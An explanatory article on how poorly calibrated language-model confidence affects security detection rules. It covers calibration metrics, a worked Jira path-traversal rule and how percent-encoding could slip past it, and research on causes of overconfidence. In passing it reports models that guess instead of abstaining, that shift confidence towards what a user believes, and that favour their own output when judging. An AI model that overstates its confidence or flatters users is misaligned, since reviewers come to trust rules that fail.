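# Overconfident language models in cybersecurity and human review of the rules they write

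## Detection rules, stated confidence and how calibration is measured

A detection rule is a pattern that a security system compares with network traffic, logs, files or mail to flag an attack. Security engineers have long written these rules by hand, but they can no longer keep up with new vulnerabilities. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026), a report on a rule generator deployed at Amazon, notes that the US National Vulnerability Database published over 48,000 new software vulnerabilities in 2025. There were more than 15 times as many high-severity ones as one internal team could write rules for. Large language models can draft rules much faster, and Amazon now uses them for this.

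A drafted rule that looks right may be too narrow, and miss an attack without any sign of failure, or too broad, and flag ordinary users as attackers. Someone has to decide which drafts to read closely, and the easiest guide would be the model's own confidence in each, but that confidence can be almost useless for telling right from wrong. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), 13 models evaluated their own answers to questions on mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. Their mean confidence differed by only 0.005 between correct and incorrect evaluations, and in 21 of the 52 pairings of model and dataset it was higher for the incorrect ones. None of the questions were about security, so the figures don't carry over directly to detection rules, but they are reason enough to test a model's confidence before relying on it.

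### What a detection rule looks like

Defenders run detection rules wherever they can inspect activity, whether on a network traffic sensor, in front of a web server, in a file scanner, or in a SIEM, the system an organisation uses to collect and search its logs. The main rule formats correspond to these locations.

- Sigma is for log events. Converters translate a Sigma rule into the query languages of many SIEM products, and the project's public collection holds more than 3,000 rules.
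- YARA is for files and the memory of running programs. A rule usually lists strings of text or bytes and then gives a true-or-false condition over them.
- Snort and Suricata are for network traffic. Their rules combine protocol, addresses and ports with content to look for in the packets.
- Web application firewall rules are for requests to a website, and the firewall can block a matching request before the application receives it.

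Although their syntax differs, these rules are all much alike: conditions on text or bytes, joined by "and", "or" and "not". They also share a weakness, because the engine matches exactly what the author wrote. For instance, a YARA text string is case-sensitive unless the author adds a modifier, and it needs another modifier to match copies encoded in Base64, a common way of representing data as plain letters and digits. If the author forgets the second modifier, the rule still loads and runs but misses every encoded copy.

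RuleForge writes its rules in JSON, a plain-text data format, and Amazon matches them against logs of web requests. The example that Garg and colleagues print covers CVE-2023-26256 (a CVE is a publicly catalogued software vulnerability with its own identifier). MITRE's *CVE-2023-26256* (2023), the official record, places the flaw in STAGIL Navigation, an add-on for the project-tracking software Jira, in versions before 2.0.52. One of the add-on's web addresses accepts a parameter named fileName. An attacker without an account can put "../" into it, which means "one folder up", and so climb out of the intended folder and read other files on the server. Security engineers call this path traversal. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-26256* (2023), the entry of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The rule is short. Taken out of its JSON brackets, it comes to two conditions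 with an "and" between them:

| Part of the request | Test | Text to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Query string | contains | `../../` |
| Path | equals | `/plugins/servlet/snjFooterNavigationConfig` |

The query string is the part of a web address after the question mark, where parameters go. The first condition is met if the query string contains "../../", two consecutive steps up the directory tree. The path is the part before the question mark, and it must match the rule's path exactly. The "and" means that both conditions must be met.

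The rule catches a request for `/plugins/servlet/snjFooterNavigationConfig?fileName=../../../../etc/passwd`, which tries to read the list of user accounts on a Linux server. It might miss the same attack written with percent-encoding, which web addresses allow and which turns "../" into `%2e%2e%2f`. The server decodes this before using it, but if the log keeps the encoded form, "../../" never appears in the query string and the rule doesn't match. Garg and colleagues don't say whether their system decodes logs before matching, so it is unclear whether the rule would miss the encoded attack.

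Changing "and" to "or" would spoil the rule in the other direction. It would then flag every ordinary request to that address, along with any request anywhere on the site whose query contains "../../". Because the altered rule would still catch every attack that the original catches, a test made only of attacks would not reveal the difference.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Sensitivity is the share of attacks that a rule flags, and specificity is the share of harmless items that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. An engineer working through a rule's alerts mostly notices its precision, which can be very low even when sensitivity and specificity are high.

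Take an invented case. A site receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. A rule catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That makes 900 true alerts and 9,999 false ones (0.1% of 9,999,000), so precision is 900 / 10,899, or about 8%. Eleven out of every twelve alerts are false. In general, with sensitivity $s$, false-alarm share $f$ (one minus specificity) and attacks making up a share $b$ of all traffic,

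$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Because $b$ is tiny, precision depends mostly on $f$. Catching all 1,000 attacks instead of 900 would raise precision only to 9%, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of harmless requests instead of 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A false-alarm share of 0.1% is hard to detect in a small test. More than a third of the time, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen harmless requests would produce no false alarms. Garg and colleagues put precision ahead of sensitivity for their own system, reasoning that a false positive marks an ordinary user as a bad actor.

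### Calibration, ranking and their measures

Sensitivity, specificity and precision describe a rule, while calibration describes how well the model's confidence in its rules agrees with how they turn out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard calibration measures all need the same two inputs for each item: a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the item is correct and 0 if it is not. An answer key supplies the label for exam questions, but researchers have to define it for detection rules. They must decide, for example, whether the rule in the invented case, with 90% sensitivity and 8% precision, counts as correct. Any calibration figure for rules depends on how they define the label.

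A model is calibrated if, among the items to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p) = p.$$

Of the rules that get 0.8, then, 80% should work. Overconfidence means that confidence is on average higher than the share of correct answers. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, measure it with a signed gap over all $N$ outputs, positive for overconfidence and negative for the reverse:

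$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i).$$

In a signed average, too much confidence in one place can cancel too little in another. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this. It sorts the items into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the absolute distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the size of the bin:

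$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score dispenses with bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, again with zero as the best value:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Discrimination is a different matter. It is how well confidence ranks correct items above incorrect ones, whatever its level, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect item at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins,

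$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct item and $p^{-}$ that of the incorrect one, and a tie by convention counts as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The False Trust rate, which Siddiq and colleagues use for insecure code, counts the errors most likely to slip past a reviewer. It is the share of all outputs that are wrong although the model gave them a confidence of 0.8 or more:

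$$\text{FT} = \frac{|\{i : p_i \ge 0.8 \text{ and } y_i = 0\}|}{N}.$$

The False Trust rate is a share of all outputs, so it can be low even when every high-confidence rule is wrong. If a model states a confidence of 0.8 or more for only 5 rules out of 100, and all 5 are wrong, its False Trust rate is 5%.

### Three invented models

Suppose three models each write ten rules, five right and five wrong. They differ only in the confidence they attach.

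| Confidence given | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC | False Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to every rule | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 to right rules, 0.8 to wrong ones | +0.35 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 to every rule | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0% |

The model with a constant confidence of 0.9 is overconfident because only half its rules work, which gives an ECE of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The model that gives 0.9 and 0.8 has two bins. Every rule in the 0.9 bin works, an error of 0.1, and every rule in the 0.8 bin fails, an error of 0.8, so its ECE is the average, 0.45. This is the worst ECE of the three, even though the model's confidence ranks every working rule above every failing one. The model with a constant 0.5 has a perfect ECE, but its scores don't help the engineer identify which five rules to fix.

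*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always yields zero ECE, as in that last case, so its evaluation also includes AUROC. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 0.8 and 0.9 fall into one bin, as they can with five wide bins, the 0.9/0.8 model's ECE drops from 0.45 to 0.35 even though its answers are the same.

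The Brier score does respond to both properties, and a standard decomposition separates them:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the squared counterpart of calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is the spread of accuracy between groups of items with different confidence, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct items and is 0.25 for all three models here. The 0.9/0.8 model has the largest possible resolution but poor reliability, and its Brier score is 0.325 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.325. The constant 0.5 model scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so it beats the 0.9/0.8 model on the Brier score too, but it can't be used to sort drafts because it gives them all the same confidence.

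A model can be good at calibration or ranking without being good at both. Calibration is easier to add afterwards. The 0.9/0.8 model gives 0.9 to every right rule and 0.8 to every wrong one, so anyone with a record of past results could relabel 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0 and get a perfect signal. Relabelling can't help the model that always states 0.5, because its right and wrong rules get the same number. But a team that fixes its threshold in advance depends on calibration. If the team accepts everything at 0.8 or above, it will accept every bad rule from the 0.9/0.8 model, despite that model's perfect ranking.

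Something like this happens with real models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the ECE of stated confidence was 0.036 and that of agreement across repeated samples was 0.043, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Agreement nevertheless had more than double the resolution. (The pooled ECE figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison is a little rough.)

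In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, a measure of how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also means withholding 52% of its valid answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from 0.95 upwards. In the published work they reviewed, AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. If detection rules behaved the same way, an engineer who wanted a 5% error rate would still have to read between about a quarter and a half of the good drafts by hand.

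Buyers of a model usually won't find calibration figures in its documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

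All of these measures take $p_i$ as given, but researchers obtain it in at least four ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Siddiq and colleagues had models write code and then, in a separate request, state the probability that the code was secure, as a number from 0 to 1 with a short explanation. In a variant, the model lists possible vulnerabilities before giving the number. Asking requires only text, so it works with any model, and it gives a figure for each output. However, the figure depends on how one asks. When a model rates a detection rule it drafted, it is rating its own answer, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models tend to be more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's.

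Token probabilities avoid the question altogether. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and it assigns each one a probability given what came before. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$, and since long outputs would always look improbable, researchers often take the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens:

$$p_{\text{token}} = p(y \mid x)^{1/T}.$$

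Token confidence depends heavily on the prompt, though it looks more objective than a number the model writes down. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Moving from a bare question to the prompt that had produced the answer raised the mean token score from 0.149 to 0.732 and its average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether stated or token confidence had the better ECE. Token confidence is also harder to interpret for detection rules. Many differently worded rules can do the same job, so a low probability may only mean that the model had several good ways to write the rule. Some providers also don't give access to token probabilities.

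Measuring confidence by agreement across repeated samples assumes that a model that can answer a question correctly will keep giving the same answer. The method puts the same question to the model $m$ times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and uses each group's share of the replies as the confidence in that answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) groups replies using a second language model that checks whether they imply each other, so "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" count as one answer. Two detection rules can differ in almost every character and match the same requests, so grouping them would probably require running them on the same traffic. Repeated sampling also multiplies the compute needed by $m$.

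Siddiq and colleagues use a somewhat questionable version, in which confidence is the share of 20 code samples per task that pass the security tests. All 20 samples therefore get the same confidence, which equals the accuracy on that task by construction. Its ECE is close to zero for the same reason as the constant 0.5 above, and, as they say, it cannot be used to tell those samples apart. Calculating it also requires the test results, which a confidence figure is supposed to stand in for.

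The remaining way is to have a second model, or the same model under a second prompt, judge the output. In RuleForge, for example, the judge receives the vulnerability description and the finished rule, and returns a probability that the rule is faulty. This takes an extra call or two per rule and gives each rule its own figure, and the prompt can ask the judge to look for particular faults, such as attacks that the rule would miss. But the judge is also a language model, and its probabilities can be overconfident in the same way as the rule-writing model's, so they need the same check against rules whose quality is known by other means.

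## Why language models overstate their confidence in security work

Some causes of overconfidence affect language models in every field, and others come from the nature of detection rules. Experiments support several of the general causes, but the support for those specific to security is mostly argument, apart from some tests on generated code.

### Confidence is generated text

A model that attaches a confidence of 0.9 to a rule generates the "0.9" the same way it generates the rule, as a likely continuation of the text so far, so the number need not match how often similar rules have worked. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, to answer questions and state a confidence in each answer. The stated confidences mostly fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of 5, and stayed high even where most of the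 answers were wrong.

GPT-4's stated confidence changed little on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When it answered directly, its expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.31. When the prompt told it to reason step by step, its ECE fell to 0.064, but only because it got more of the problems right (93.6%). It gave every answer a confidence of 100%, so these ratings could not help anyone find the 6.4% it got wrong.

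Xiong and colleagues suggest that models favor high, round confidence scores because they imitate the way people talk about confidence. Earlier work had found similar patterns in the kind of text models learn from, but Xiong and colleagues' experiments don't test this explanation. The clustering around these scores is well supported, and it also appears when models write detection rules. When Garg and colleagues had a model state its confidence in each rule as it wrote it, the scores all fell between 0.7 and 0.9. A narrow range becomes overconfidence when the task gets harder and the scores don't drop.

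### What post-training changes

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

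Base models tend to be well calibrated, at least in their token probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why they should be. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)],$$

where $x$ is a text from the training distribution $p$ and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. Collect all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the total probability that the model gives this group and the group's real share of the training distribution. Now multiply the model's probabilities for the group by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything still sums to one. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ has exactly the size of the calibration gap:

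$$\delta = \left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1}.$$

If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change should learn it during training. A $\delta$ near zero is a weaker property than a low expected calibration error (ECE) because it concerns only one threshold, but the argument explains why pretraining pushes models towards calibration. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which optimises a different objective.

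In charts from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model's probabilities match its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but the match is worse after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all the base models it tested were calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned this way were underconfident on one mathematics dataset and overconfident on another. Since models can err in either direction, there must be another reason why they are so often overconfident.

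Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, may be part of the explanation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes a 2025 finding that these models often give higher scores to high-confidence responses, whether or not the responses are correct. Training a language model on such scores would teach it to sound sure.

Researchers disagree about which part of post-training makes models overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame both instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the problem to reinforcement learning. In its experiment, further supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. This makes sense because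 supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. But the training data covered the same seven benchmark tasks as the test, so the result may not hold for a task such as writing detection rules.

Most of this evidence concerns models' internal probabilities, but engineers usually see the confidence a model states in its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training also altered stated confidence, even as task performance improved. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites work from 2023 in which instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. Post-training can damage calibration, but it is unknown how much of the overconfidence in stated figures comes from it.

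### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues treat errors and overconfidence as separate problems with separate causes. They trace errors to pretraining, and argue that a base model will make some even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is to look at a text and say whether it is valid. The test for this task is half valid texts from the training distribution and half random errors, and the model "accepts" a text if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid texts. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate on this "is it valid" test, the share of errors in what the model writes satisfies

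$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't infer it from any pattern, and the validity test is close to a coin flip, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is near 1/2. The second term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so a calibrated base model will nearly always get the date wrong. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

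Detection rules need some similarly arbitrary details. Knowing how path traversal works would not lead a model to guess that the vulnerable address in the Jira add-on ends in `snjFooterNavigationConfig`. A model that has the address in its prompt can copy it, as RuleForge's model could, but one working from a vague description would probably have to recall or invent it.

The bound also implies that a model that makes no such errors must have a large $\delta$. Some loss of calibration in this technical sense is therefore desirable, because a good assistant should answer "I don't know" where a base model would spread its probability over 365 dates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain.

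Kalai and colleagues think models guess anyway because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from a guess and zero from abstaining, so guessing is better even at $p = 0.01$. A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a guess is worth

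$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. For a model that is 60% likely to be right:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which grades a software patch by whether it passes its tests.

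Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring models on accuracy rewards guessing over abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

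They then put the scoring rule into the question itself and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, Kalai and colleagues report, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. If a model gets a share $c$ of the questions right and a share $e$ wrong, a negative score at penalty $L$ means $c < Le$, or

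$$\frac{c}{c+e} < \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Under a rule that made answering worthwhile only above 75% certainty, fewer than 75% of the answers the models gave were right. When the threshold was 90%, fewer than 90% were right. This is good evidence that fairly recent models are overconfident on questions with clear answers.

The study is weaker evidence about what causes overconfidence, because its arithmetic proves that the usual grading rewards guessing but not that this grading made the models overconfident. It does show how the grading could have done so. When the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed, the models made fewer errors but their accuracy also fell. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the change.

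Rule writing shows a hint of the same behaviour. Garg and colleagues tested their generator on ten vulnerabilities described in ordinary prose and gave it an explicit option to refuse. It refused when they deliberately gave it incomplete descriptions. But its rules were most often rejected because no rule for web requests could have detected the vulnerability, so it should have refused in those cases too.

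### Agreeing with the user and favouring its own text

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues, say that reinforcement learning from human feedback can increase it, and that models then shift their confidence towards what the user believes. An engineer who asks "Is this rule correct?" may get a yes partly because the question favours that answer. Garg and colleagues mention sycophancy as one reason to ask a model to look for faults instead, but they don't measure its effect.

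Sycophancy seems to explain overconfidence better when an engineer pastes in their own rule than when a model rates its own draft, because in an automated system no user has expressed an opinion for the model to agree with. Models are also more confident in answers presented as their own. If sycophancy were the main cause, they should be more confident in answers presented as the user's.

Self-preference is a separate bias, in which a model judging text favours its own writing. The usual reference is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. Garg and colleagues cite self-preference as a possible weakness of RuleForge, where models from the Claude family both write and judge the rules. They haven't compared these judgements with those of a model from another family, so self-preference is still only suspected for detection rules.

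The effect of presenting an answer as the model's own is different from self-preference, in which a judge favours wording like its own. The comparison keeps the answer the same and changes only its apparent author, so the model can't be responding to its own style. Presenting a rule as someone else's might reduce the first effect, but it wouldn't stop self-preference.

Moving the assessment to a fresh conversation helps somewhat. Xiong and colleagues found that this gave the most consistent improvement of the prompts they compared for GPT-4, though another prompt did better for GPT-3.5. But when Siddiq and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate request, models still greatly overestimated the security of their code.

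### What the model can't see when it writes a rule

Whether a detection rule works depends on facts that usually aren't in the prompt. A model can't determine from the description of CVE-2023-26256 whether a particular organisation decodes `%2e%2e%2f` in its logs before matching, or how many of its ordinary requests contain "../../". If a Sigma rule refers to a log field that the organisation's system stores under another name, the rule loads but never matches anything. Precision is especially hard to judge from a prompt, because the model has no sample of the harmless traffic that the rule might flag.

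Garg and colleagues point out that the description of a vulnerability may also include examples of malicious requests, but it includes no harmless requests that resemble them. A model that checks its draft rule against the description can therefore test whether the rule matches malicious requests, but not whether it also matches harmless ones. The version of the Jira rule with "or" in place of "and" would pass this check. This probably raises the model's confidence, but Garg and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would need to supply harmless near-misses and measure whether the model's stated confidence falls.

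Attackers also react to rules. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, among the general causes of error. In most fields the shift is accidental, but an attacker who notices that a request is blocked has a reason to rewrite it. A confidence of 0.9 might therefore be right on the day the engineer deploys the rule and too high a month later. This doesn't show that models fail to account for adaptation when they produce the figure, and none of the experiments described here tests that.

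Finally, a rule can look right because its syntax is right. Xiong and colleagues give an example from ordinary language, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows." The sentence is false, but its token probabilities are high because every word fits naturally. Garg and colleagues give a similarly flawed pattern for detecting SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web request. The pattern is syntactically valid, but it matches any query parameter containing a single quote, so it would flag a customer searching for O'Brien.

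There is direct evidence that fluent code can get high token probabilities even when it is insecure. In tests by Siddiq and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's token confidence averaged well above 0.9 on code that was secure about 14% of the time. It is less certain whether fluent syntax also raises the confidence that a model states in words.

### The execution brittleness hypothesis

Siddiq and colleagues combine some of these ideas in a hypothesis they call execution brittleness. Generated code can look plausible and still fail because of conditions hidden from the model, such as a missing software library, a configuration setting or an assumption in the test program. Many vulnerabilities, by contrast, are visible in the code, such as the use of `pickle`, a Python module that can run an attacker's commands when it loads untrusted data. If the hypothesis is right, hidden runtime conditions cause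 more of the miscalibration than weak knowledge of security does.

Such a condition can be as small as a line break. In one of their examples, the test program expected the output "Greetings!" followed by a line break, and GPT-4o-mini's code failed the test because it left out the line break.

Their first piece of evidence is that all three models they tested were worse calibrated about whether code worked than about whether it was secure. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. The models' average confidence that their code worked, calculated by adding the average gap between confidence and results to the success rate, was between about 0.91 and 0.97, although the share of code that worked ranged from 14% to 54%. For security, average confidence was between about 0.24 and 0.54. The models may have known more about security, or they may have given lower numbers whenever a question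 mentioned it. The ECE doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and an AUROC for each question would have been more informative.

Calibration was much worse on patches to real software projects than on small self-contained programs. A patch counted as insecure if the project could no longer be built into a running program. GPT-4o-mini's expected calibration error was 0.463 on the small programs, 0.661 on all patches and 0.499 on patches that built. Build failures therefore account for 82% of the increase (0.162 of 0.198). They account for 58% of the increase for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 45% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

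This is better evidence because it shows that much of the extra error came from code that didn't run. But a build can fail because of an ordinary mistake or a hidden condition, and the models were given up to 50,000 tokens of the project's code. Siddiq and colleagues didn't test whether a model's confidence becomes more accurate when it is given the missing information, which would separate the two explanations.

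The hypothesis suits detection rules, which depend on log formats and traffic much as programs depend on libraries and settings. This is an analogy, though, because the experiments were on code.

Siddiq and colleagues also removed all the code that failed its functional tests and recalculated the ECE for security, which fell by 31% to 39%. They read this as further support for execution brittleness, but another explanation involves the question they asked.

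### Right about a different question

The model's confidence may be reasonable for the question as written but not for the one the user meant. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They exclude such cases from their definition of an error because the prompt and the answer alone don't show that anything is wrong.

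When a language model is asked "How confident are you that this rule is correct?" about a detection rule, "correct" could mean that the rule has valid syntax, that it matches the published attack, that it also matches variants, or that most of its alerts on a certain company's traffic will be real attacks. The prompt often contains enough information to judge the first two, but the engineer usually needs to know the last. A confidence of 0.9 could be perfectly calibrated for matching the published attack even if only 8% of the rule's alerts are real attacks.

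The security test by Siddiq and colleagues has a mismatch of exactly this kind. Their prompt asked how likely the code was to be secure "assuming the code passes functional tests". Their scoring then counted all code that failed those tests as insecure. A model that answered the question perfectly would have looked overconfident. The size of the effect follows from their figures, which include two sets of results for stated security confidence that don't agree:

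| Model | Code that works | Code that works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Average stated confidence, main results | Average stated confidence, comparison with function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 14% | 39% | 60% | 54% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 54% | 17% | 31% | 40% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14% | 6% | 44% | 47% | 26% |

The researchers compared the stated confidence with the share of all code that worked and was secure. For the question in the prompt, the fairer comparison is with the secure share of working code. On that basis GPT-4o-mini is still clearly overconfident, but by 15 to 21 percentage points instead of 40 to 46. Qwen3-Coder-Next is about right in the main results and underconfident in the other set, and Gemini-2.0-Flash is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. (These averages include confidence in code that didn't work, so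 the comparison is approximate.)

The objection explains a large part of the average overconfidence in this test. It also explains at least some of the improvement from removing broken code, which removes the samples where the question and the scoring don't match. But it doesn't explain everything, because the expected calibration error (ECE) on working code alone was still 0.294 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.153 for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 0.286 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The confidence often failed to match the results even on the question in the prompt.

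Ambiguity explains the SimpleQA results even less well. Those questions had definite answers and the prompt stated how the scoring worked, yet all four models still answered too often. A figure that is right for a narrower question also misleads an engineer, unless the prompt and the report both make clear which question it applies to.

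## Calibration measured on threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and generated code

Researchers have measured calibration on threat reports and program code, and both are closely related to rule writing. An engineer usually drafts a rule from a written account of an attack, and a rule, like a program, has to work when it runs. Calibration was poor in both areas. But several published figures conflict with others in the same paper, and one misreading makes the problem look smaller than it is.

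### Facts taken from threat reports

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, much of it published as long reports in ordinary prose. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 of these reports, which averaged about 3,000 words and covered 86 attacker groups. Earlier tests had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs. Full reports are harder because a report on one group often mentions others that use the same techniques, and a model can pick the wrong one.

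The models had two tasks. In extraction, they read a report and named the group, the campaign (the group plus a start date), the CVEs exploited and the attack vector (the way in, such as an email attachment). In generation, they received only a group's name and description and had to supply other facts about it from memory.

Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration for GPT-4o alone, because the other two models didn't give access to token probabilities. They took the confidence in a fact to be the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so their results don't show what GPT-4o would have said if asked how sure it was. They compared GPT-4o with instructions only, with a few worked examples added to the prompt (few-shot prompting), and after fine-tuning on 70% of the data. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE), where 0 is perfect:

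| Task | Fact | Instructions only | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Group | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Extraction | Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Extraction | CVEs | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Extraction | Attack vectors | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Generation | Goals | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Generation | Country | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Generation | Type of group | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
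| Generation | CVEs | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Generation | Attack vectors | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

CVE extraction matters most for rule writing, since the CVE determines which flaw the rule is for. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's precision on this task from 67% to 74% and its recall from 87% to 92%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.28 to 0.35. A team that chose its prompt by accuracy would therefore add the examples and end up with less reliable confidence scores. Fine-tuning lowered the ECE to 0.18, but recall fell to 69%.

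Mezzi and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident. ECE alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. With instructions only, GPT-4o named the right group 87% of the time, so even a confidence of 1 in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.13, below the reported 0.16. If both figures cover the same answers, GPT-4o must have been underconfident in some of them. Multiplying token probabilities probably caused this, since each extra token in a name or date lowers the product.

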